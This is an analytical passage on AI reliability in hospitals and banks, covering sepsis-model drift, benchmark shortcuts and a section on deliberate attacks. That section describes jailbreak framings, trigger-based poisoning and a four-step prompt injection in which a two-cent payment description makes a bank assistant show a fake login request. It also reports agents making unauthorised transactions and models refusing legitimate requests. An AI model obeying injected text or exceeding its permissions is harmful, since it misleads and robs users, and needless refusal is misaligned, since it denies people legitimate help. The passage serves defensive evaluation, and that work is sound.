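The best-known failure of this kind involved a conventional statistical model, not a language model. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American hospital records software company, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. University of Michigan researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

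Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

Different definitions of sepsis, as well as different patients, contributed to the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well under that definition by detecting signs that a doctor has already recognised the illness. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

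Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital tunes on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but the differences between sites remained large. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alarm threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold.

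The prevalence of sepsis alone would not have predicted these differences. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth in Cleveland, yet 20% of flagged patients there had it, compared with 13% at Michigan. The model raised far fewer false alarms in Cleveland. Wong and colleagues think the model works better for sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital than for sepsis in complex patients who have been there for days.

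### Shortcuts and leaked questions

A shortcut is a pattern that leads a model to the right answer on familiar data for the wrong reason. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia from the words "cough" and "fever" without using the X-ray. It would do well until it was used on patients whose cough has another cause.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether leading models of the time were using shortcuts to answer questions. They selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the images and 38% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. Its score without images fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so it had probably been using the familiar set of options to find the answer. GPT-4o often refused to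 answer without the images, as a doctor would want, and so scored only 3%.

In another test, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a simpler change. They took questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. All six models did worse:

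| | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |

The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models partly match patterns instead of reasoning. That is plausible, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost least. But the changed question is also harder, because a test-taker must rule out every remaining option instead of recognising a good one. The study did not give the questions to doctors, so nobody knows how much their scores would have fallen, and all six models are now old.

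Newer models still depend on the answer options in multiple-choice questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored about 95% on MedQA. When they removed the options and asked for a written answer, average accuracy across their question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Accuracy fell most for the two models trained specially for medicine. Clinicians don't choose from a list of answers when they see patients, so the lower figure is probably closer to clinical work, although some exam questions have several reasonable answers without the options.

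Models can also get high scores from memory, because developers train them on text from the internet, where exam questions and their answers circulate. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. But they were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorised questions do not account for most of their success. The test is imperfect, because a model may work out a question from distinctive options, or remember one it fails to reconstruct.

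Other researchers compare a model's scores on medical cases from before and after its training data end. In *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older cases and nearly ten points less on newer ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models did worse on newer cases, but the largest fall was about 4%. This somewhat understates the difference, because the study compared the newer cases with the full set, which includes them. Leaked questions could explain such falls, but so could a model's lack of medical knowledge that appeared after its training.

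### Typing errors, tone and extra text

Models can also respond differently when the form of an input changes but its medical content does not. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) altered texts by adding typing errors, substituting words that sound alike ("heel" for "heal"), or deleting words. They gave the texts to three language models, which had to judge the sentiment of a message, classify a medical abstract or answer a question about a patient's notes. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results, and fell by more than half in 15.

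The 270 results overlap because the researchers scored the same conditions in several ways. There were 72 separate conditions, and the four with catastrophic falls all involved deleted words. A model can usually guess the meaning of a misspelt word, but deleting a word may remove the key fact. Some of the improvements were due to chance in how the answers were marked. One model labelled an abstract on gallbladder cancer as a tumour, which the answer key counted as wrong. When the researchers garbled the word "cancer", the model chose "digestive system disease", which the key counted as correct.

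Misleading content lowers performance more than unusual wording does. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that misleading context lowered the performance of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, by eight percentage points, while changed vocabulary did not lower it.

The tone of a patient's message can also affect a model's accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models, none of them current, and ten physicians whether patients should look after themselves, see a doctor or have a test. The researchers rewrote some cases in more emotional or more hesitant language, and changed or removed the patient's gender in others. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten points when the patient's language was more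 colourful. When the researchers looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions, the models lost between 1 and 14 points on average, while the physicians hardly changed. Selecting cases by the physicians' consistency favours the physicians, but the result is still reasonable evidence that the models reacted to details that most doctors ignored.

When instructions are reworded, a model's advice on what to do seems to change more than its diagnosis. In *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) gave three small models the same emergency cases with slightly different instructions, such as a politer or more urgent request. By the last stage of each case, the top recommended action differed from the one under the neutral instruction in 25% to 58% of comparisons. The models' estimates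 of the diagnosis changed less. Harada did not measure whether either recommendation was correct.

Recent models still have this problem, though to very different degrees. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 changed its diagnosis in about 31% of cases when the researchers added repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased evidence, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Outside medicine, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short programs would do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original questions. After small changes to the inputs, GPT-5.2's performance fell by about a fifth, while Gemini's did not fall. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, GPT-5 did much worse when patients'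 stories became emotional, but all four leading models still recognised which cases were urgent.

### Whether the changes could happen in a clinic

A fall in accuracy on a test matters to a hospital only if similar situations could arise there. Chang and colleagues judged that 11 of 33 robustness studies used clinically plausible situations, 19 used implausible ones, and three were mixed. In 15 of the 19 implausible studies, the researchers tried to deceive the model, for example by asking it to explain why a wrong answer was right. Another three of the 19 used inputs that no clinic would produce, such as notes with medical terms replaced by a masking symbol, and the remaining one swapped the patient's gender.

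By these rules, the changes of tone in Gourabathina and colleagues' study are more informative for a hospital than the changes of gender. Joshi and colleagues' harshest condition, which removed up to half of the words, also looks unrealistic, since missing information in a real note would more likely be marked "not documented". Nearly all the studies in the review tested a single prompt, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as results come in. The review's search ended in September 2025, so the review does not cover most tests of current models.

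### When the developer changes the model

A deployer can face a shift even if its patients or customers stay the same, because the developer can change the model. Suppose an insurer validates a model that handles 950 of 1,000 test claims correctly, and the developer replaces it with one that handles 960 correctly. The new model is better on average, but it might fix 40 of the old errors and introduce 30 new ones. The insurer has trained its staff to look for the old errors, and nobody is watching for the new ones.

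Settings can also stop working when a model is replaced. The University of Michigan's study of Epic's first sepsis model used an alarm score of 6, while the second version needed scores between 14 and 37 to catch 60% of cases. A hospital that installed the better model but kept the old setting could have sent its nurses far too many alerts. A hospital that sends a language model's low-confidence answers to a doctor needs to check that the new model's confidence scores still separate right answers from wrong ones. In the Princeton tests, they did so less well in the newer of two generations of Google's Gemini Flash.

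Providers update models without notice, so Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded the exact model identifier and time of every request. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026) used the companies' consumer websites, where they could record only the model name shown on screen.

That study also suggests how much replacing a model could matter. On 105 cases of gum disease, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the experts' full classification in 99.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 85.7%. When Claude got the stage wrong, it rated the disease as less serious than it was. A clinic that had validated one model would have learned little about the other. An update from the same developer may make less difference, but the clinic cannot know without testing it. The US Food and Drug Administration faces the same problem when a company changes a medical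 product that the agency has already reviewed.

### What helps, and what remains unsolved

Training a model on more varied data leaves fewer situations that are new to it, and retraining adds recent examples. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud detector over four successive periods. Without retraining, its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained version scored 0.22 in the last period, so retraining only slowed the decline.

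Fraud is especially hard to keep up with because a bank may learn only weeks later which payments were fraudulent. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that is designed to adapt without retraining. One language model scores each payment, another suggests new rules based on confirmed mistakes, and a conventional program accepts only the rules that past data support. The system detected a new burst of fraud and scored somewhat higher than a regularly retrained conventional model. It still cannot learn from a mistake until the mistake is confirmed.

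Retrieval, which looks up current documents and adds them to the prompt, can make up for a model's outdated knowledge. But it also lengthens the prompt, and irrelevant text was one of the things that changed Claude Opus 4.8's diagnoses. Additional software around the model cut those changes from about 31% to 3%. A stable diagnosis may still be wrong, so a hospital would also need to check accuracy. Web search can also spoil tests, as the Princeton group found on GAIA. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) studies the same problem with medical exam questions.

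Instructions are an easier remedy, but the results are mixed. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested prompts about whether there was enough evidence to answer, using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other recent models on degraded clinical inputs. As its title indicates, safety gains depended on who judged the answers, and some models became less helpful.

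Testing a model on the deployer's own cases, called local validation, is the most direct way to address differences between sites. It is worth the effort because the right alarm setting differed so much between hospitals in the sepsis study. But a local test covers only patients from the past few months, and a small hospital may have too few serious cases to measure how often a rare error occurs.

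Monitoring is meant to catch changes after deployment. Software can compare this month's inputs with last year's without knowing any correct answers, and it would quickly detect a new coding system. It would miss a pure concept shift, in which the inputs look the same but the right answers have changed. To detect that, the deployer needs the true outcomes, but these may arrive late and the model can influence them. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had received antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alarm that prompts doctors to order both can therefore make the model look more accurate, although Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced.

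Finally, a deployer can ask the developer for a fixed version, or run an open model on its own machines. A fixed version prevents unannounced changes until the developer retires it, and then the deployer has to validate a replacement on the developer's timetable. An open model can stay the same indefinitely, but many hospitals can only afford to run small ones, and in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests the smaller models scored 8.7 percentage points lower on average than larger models from the same companies. A model that never changes also falls further behind current medicine every year, and a bank that keeps one gives fraudsters more time to learn how to evade it.

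## How well models resist deliberate attack

An attacker deliberately looks for cases that are difficult for a model, whereas a change in a hospital's patients produces them only by accident. Suppose one message in a million would make a bank's assistant reveal another customer's balance. Honest customers might never write that message, but an attacker can use software to write and send messages until one works.

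If A is the set of inputs that the attacker is able to send, the model f is vulnerable when

f(x) does what the attacker wants for at least one x in A

If a filter blocks one wording, attackers try another, so a defence that stops every attack from an old list may stop few new ones. SecurityWeek reports that adapting attacks to the defences of Google's Gemini 2.0 raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

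### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned data

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Someone might ask a pharmacy's chatbot for help making a poison and present the request as research for a novel, or spread it over several messages that each look harmless. *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a guide from Future AGI, which sells protective software, describes a 2024 experiment in which Microsoft researchers automated the multi-message approach. Most tasks took fewer than five turns on average.

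In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, because the model reads the attacker's hidden instructions while working for the user. For example, a referral letter could contain hidden instructions for a hospital's triage assistant to mark the case as urgent. The model receives the hospital's instructions and the letter as one long text, and only its training determines which parts it follows. OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and also uses the term for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, which it calls "direct" prompt injection.

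Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns a false fact or a harmful behavior. Ordinary tests can easily miss it, since it may appear only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. A bank that retrains its fraud detector on recent payments is exposed to a simple version of this attack, because fraudulent payments that pass as genuine become wrong examples in the next round of training. The attack figures that developers publish for jailbreaks and prompt injection are not evidence of how well a model resists poisoning.

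### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, but people disagree about what counts as a success. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek.

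The number of attempts matters just as much. If attempts are independent, the pass@k formula from tests of consistency also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in k attempts. A 1% attack success rate sounds low, but over 100 attempts it becomes

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in tests by the security company Gray Swan. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt result.

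| Attempts | Observed success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on ten scenarios have an average success rate of 1%, but the rate is 10% in one scenario and zero in the other nine. After 100 attempts at each, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in that one scenario, or 10% of the total. If the rate were 1% in every scenario, the attacker would be expected to succeed in about 63% of them.

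The formula may underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on later attempts. A company can stop the attempts if it notices them and closes the account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists monitoring and account enforcement after launch among the company's safeguards. But once an attack works, the attacker can often reuse it against everyone who uses the same assistant.

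### The two-cent payment

The Dutch bank bunq has more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app that answers questions about their accounts. In April 2026, Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, described how a payment of €0.02 could turn the assistant into a channel for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or other secrets. The article comes from Blue41, the security firm that found the weakness and helped the bank to fix it, so it is an interested party's account. The attack had four steps:

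1. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 and writes instructions to the assistant in the payment's description.
2. The customer asks the assistant to show recent payments.
3. The bank's software fetches the payments and puts them, with the attacker's text, into the model's prompt.
4. The model follows the attacker's instructions, and the assistant shows the customer a false request to log in again.

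In a controlled demonstration, Blue41 showed that an attacker could make a false request appear inside a bank's own app by sending the customer a payment, without access to the customer's phone. The request could mention real payments, which makes it far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. Sending the same payment to 100,000 customers would cost a criminal €2,000, or €20 per stolen login if only one customer in a thousand gave away their details.

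The model wrongly treated the text of a payment description as instructions. The description came from the bank's own records, but a stranger had written it. A crude attack triggered the bank's filters, but Blue41's more careful wording looked like ordinary payment text when the filter checked it alone. It became harmful only when the model read it together with the customer's question.

Blue41 and the bank discussed several remedies: giving the assistant fewer payment descriptions, separating data from instructions, restricting the links it can show, and watching for unusual answers. They then jointly tested the bank's changes and concluded that these had fixed the weakness. The tests are reasonable evidence that the changes stop the attacks they tried, but attackers may try others.

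Withholding the descriptions is probably the most dependable of these remedies, because text that never reaches the model cannot mislead it. An assistant can add up a month's spending from dates and amounts alone, but it needs the description to tell a customer what a payment was for, so the bank cannot always leave it out.

### What the developers report

OpenAI trains a separate model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models, and uses the attacks to train and test new models. In the company's tests of hidden instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.77% of the time, and two smaller versions, Terra and Luna, failed slightly less often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model failed 0.21% of the time on hidden instructions and 0.01% of the time on direct attacks.

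Astra had trained against the same kind of attacker that produced these tests, so the figures may overstate its resistance. The card also includes a test by Gray Swan, based on 1,810 attacks from its own public competitions in early 2026. The attacks tried to make agents steal or destroy data, break into systems or move money without permission. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

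OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks with a fixed set of difficult prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had not contributed to Astra's training data. In a further test, the attacker could change its approach after each answer, and Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of n attempts. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that protect its public products, so those products should be harder to jailbreak than the model alone.

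According to Future AGI, Google reported that hidden instructions succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 0.7% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, over 15 adaptive attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the August model card for one of its cheaper models, gives no such figure. A hospital or bank that uses a Flash model to save money cannot assume that it resists attacks as well as Argon.

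In February 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. In Anthropic's tests of the same model operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reports. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The environment can therefore matter more than the model, so a bank should not rely on a coding result to judge an agent that fills in website forms.

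According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic reported in June that adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. It also said that Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a more capable successor, in September.

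| Model | Test of hidden instructions | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own, with an automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, adaptive attacks | 15 | 0.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
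| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |

Most of these figures are not comparable. Astra's two results differ by a factor of 40. The number of attempts explains part of this gap, but a 0.21% rate would rise to only about 3% over 15 independent attempts. The rest presumably comes from different attacks and scenarios.

The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts at one scenario would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is far safer. A buyer needs to know which rate the developer has published.

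The Gray Swan results for Astra and Argon are the closest to a fair comparison. At face value, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in about one scenario in 12 against Astra and one in 140 against Argon. But the tests may have differed, because OpenAI describes a fixed set of past attacks and Google describes adaptive ones. Each developer also chose which version of its model to enter and which safeguards to switch on, and developers use such figures to sell their models. The gap is large enough to suggest that Argon resists these attacks better, but a bank should run both models on the same attacks before relying on this difference.

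### Tests by outsiders

Governments and security companies have organised much larger tests. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a challenge in 2025 in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. VentureBeat reports that every model failed at least once.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), released in March 2026, reports the results of a competition to test whether attackers could use hidden instructions to take control of an agent without the user noticing. Gray Swan designed the competition with the UK institute, its US counterpart, and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all.

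These results show that none of the models was immune, but they provide little information about how often attacks succeed. The March competition averaged about 21,000 attacks per model. With that many independent attempts, even a model that failed once in 5,000 attempts would have a 98% chance of failing at least once. A buyer would learn more from the attack success rate for each model at a stated number of attempts.

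The competitions are also not fully independent of the developers. OpenAI helped design the March competition and later built a copy of it to test how well GPT-Red could attack in unfamiliar situations. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but a good score on Gray Swan's benchmark may therefore partly reflect practice on similar problems.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had used fixed sets of attacks and reported success rates close to zero for those attacks. VentureBeat reports that when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

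That is strong evidence against trusting a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed list of attacks. It is weaker evidence about the newest models, because developers now train them against automated attackers that also adapt. The success rates against Astra and Argon are much lower than 90%, though none of the published tests gave an attacker unlimited time to study one bank's or hospital's assistant.

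### Training, filters, permissions and approval

Developers train the model to ignore hidden instructions and refuse disguised requests. This can work very well against attacks that resemble the training examples. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one kind of direct attack, which GPT-Red discovered, worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have to keep repeating the training as attackers find new methods. Google describes protecting Gemini in its office software as continuous work, with its own testers and outside programmes searching for new attacks.

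A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Filters are easy to add and stop crude attacks. But when attacks are rare, most of a filter's alarms may be false, as with a test for a rare disease. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day, 100 of which contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise about 10,000 false alarms to find 95 attacks.

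A false alarm does almost no harm if the bank only keeps the payment's description away from the assistant. But if the bank blocks the payment, 10,000 customers a day will have legitimate payments stopped.

Limited permissions reduce the damage when training and filters fail. An assistant that can read payments but not make them cannot send a customer's money to a thief, whatever its prompt contains. Similarly, a hospital's assistant could draft a prescription but leave a doctor to issue it. According to VentureBeat, a rule that Meta published in October 2025 requires protections such as approvals and emergency stops to sit outside the model. Ordinary software can enforce a payment limit even if an attacker completely controls what the model writes. Bank supervisors also care about what agents are allowed to do.

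Restricting an assistant's permissions limits what it can do and does not prevent every harm. The attack on bunq's assistant did not require the assistant to be able to move money, because the false message was itself the harm. Similarly, an assistant that only summarises referral letters could leave out an allergy if one of the letters contained an instruction to do so.

Human approval means that the agent must stop and ask before it takes an important step. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that told the agent when to ask the user. The share of tests with a harmful result was:

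| | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful result | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal. It helped Astra less, partly because Astra made fewer mistakes without it, and it did not reduce data leaks. The tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions instead of hidden attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of how well approval would work against an attacker. They were also deliberately difficult, so the failure rates do not predict how often an agent will fail in an ordinary office.

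In OpenAI's test, confirmation by a person depended on the model requesting it. A bank could instead program its payment system to block any transfer that a person has not confirmed. Either way, approval takes time, and it works only if the person checks the request. An employee who approves 200 routine payments a day may well approve a fraudulent one too.

### Requests that a model wrongly refuses

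A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. A defence therefore also has to be judged on over-refusal, meaning how often it makes the model refuse legitimate requests. A doctor treating an overdose may need to ask how much of a drug is lethal, and a bank's fraud team may want a realistic phishing message for training staff. Both requests resemble ones that a model should refuse, and the doctor may have little time to rephrase.

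Anthropic's Fable 5 has filters that screen for requests about biology, chemistry and some other subjects. Depending on the settings, the system either refuses these requests or passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user. Anthropic warns that the filters are imperfect and may interfere with legitimate use, according to *Behold Mythos!*. A hospital that tested Fable 5 on general questions could therefore get answers from Opus 4.8 when its pharmacists ask about toxic drugs.

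Models that become better at resisting misuse sometimes, but not always, refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures over its predecessors. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse on both in automated text tests, with unjustified refusals up by 0.84 percentage points and unsafe answers up by 1.17. Google says that these results vary and that its reviewers found most of the answers flagged as unsafe were false alarms or not serious.

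These tests are general, but a hospital's or bank's legitimate requests are unusually likely to mention poisons, overdoses, stolen identities or money laundering. A deployer can measure how often its product refuses legitimate requests by running a few hundred of its own staff's past questions through the finished product and counting the refusals. It should use the same settings for this as for measuring attacks, since a stricter filter can block more attacks while also refusing more legitimate requests.

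## Why developers compete on reliability

Extra testing, training and filtering cost a developer money and can delay its products, so it needs a reason to do more than the minimum. There are three commercial arguments for doing so. First, leading models are becoming alike in capability, so customers look for other differences, such as reliability. Second, hospitals and banks, which answer to regulators, can refuse a supplier they do not trust. Third, a model that makes few enough errors can work without a person checking each result, so customers can give it far more to do.

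Even if all three steps hold, they show only that developers have a motive to compete on reliability. Three other questions need their own evidence, which is fairly good on whether buyers want reliability, patchy on whether developers differ in it and thin on whether competition improves it.

### Similar models and cautious buyers

Leads in capability do not last long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months. If a hospital takes a year to choose and install a model, a rival may have overtaken that model by then, so the hospital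 has good reason to base its choice on something more lasting than a lead in capability.

But a few months' lead can still shift a lot of revenue between developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by the company's own standards. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this was partly because customers found its models weaker in practice than OpenAI's. This suggests that customers still notice which model is better. "Weaker in practice" could include less reliable, but his account doesn't establish which qualities the customers cared about.

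The second step depends on what buyers check before they refuse a supplier. The most prominent refusal of 2026 was not about errors. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow every lawful use of it, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or give up purchases. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with how long Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use Fable. Because a bank can refuse a supplier, developers have a reason to satisfy whatever the bank checks, which may be data storage or paperwork more than the error rate.

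### When a human check stops being worth its cost

The third step is the most important, because it explains how reliability could make the whole market larger. Suppose a model does a task that saves a company $10 of labour. A person can check the result for $4 and catches every error. An error that nobody catches costs $200. If p is the model's error rate, the average value of each task is

with the check: 10 − 4 = $6

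without the check: 10 − 200p

Dropping the check is worthwhile only when 10 − 200p is more than 6, so p must be below 2%. In general, the threshold is the cost of the check divided by the cost of an uncaught error.

| Error rate | Value per task with the check | Value per task without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.00 | $0.00 |
| 3% | $6.00 | $4.00 |
| 2% | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 1% | $6.00 | $8.00 |
| 0.1% | $6.00 | $9.80 |

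In this simple case, a developer that cuts its error rate from 5% to 3% gives the customer nothing, because the customer still has to check everything. Cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth $2 a task, or $2 million a year to a customer with a million tasks. In practice somebody also has to correct the errors found in checking, so improvements above the threshold are worth something too.

Customers can also use a more reliable model for more tasks. A hospital with ten reviewers who each check 100 letters a day can use the model for at most 1,000 letters a day. If the model is reliable enough that the hospital no longer needs the reviewers, that limit disappears, and the developer can sell the hospital much more use of the model.

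The error rate below which dropping the check saves money falls quickly as the harm grows. If an uncaught error costs $20,000 and the check still costs $4, the model has to make fewer than one error in 5,000 tasks. A careless check raises this threshold, even though the model is no safer, because the check prevents less loss. If an uncaught error costs $200 and reviewers catch only half of the errors, the company can save money by dropping the check at any error rate below 4%.

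A model that gives useful warnings about its own errors can reach the threshold sooner. Suppose a model gets 30 of 1,000 tasks wrong, which is too many to leave unchecked, but it gives low confidence to 100 tasks that include 25 of the errors. The company can check those 100 and leave the other 900, in which only five errors remain. The total value is

1,000 × $10 − 100 × $4 − 5 × $200 = $8,600

That is $8.60 a task, compared with $6 if the company checks everything and $4 if it checks nothing, without any improvement in the model's accuracy. This gives developers a commercial reason to care about discrimination, the measure on which some newer models did worse than older ones in the Princeton tests.

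OpenAI does not yet advise its customers to take the third step for important work. It offers a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. But *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for developers who use the monitor, advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions, because the monitor can miss problems and stop legitimate work.

### What users and companies say they want

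The largest study of users supports the claim that reliability matters to them. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 26.7% of them raised unreliability as a concern, compared with 22.3% who raised jobs and the economy and 21.9% who raised the loss of human control over decisions. People raised 2.3 concerns on average.

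Anthropic also compared the benefits and harms that people described. For decision-making, 22% said AI helped and 37% said its unreliability got in the way. This was the only one of five comparisons in which more people described the harm than the benefit. About four-fifths of those who described the harm had experienced it themselves.

People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised the subject at nearly twice the average rate. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable answers, yet lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had improved their decisions. They may benefit from AI even when they have to check its answers, like the customer in the example who checks every result and still gains $6.

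The study's participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so it missed anyone who had given up on Claude because of its mistakes. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. The question about concerns covered ways AI could develop against a person's values, not what people would pay for, and few participants were choosing a model for a hospital or bank.

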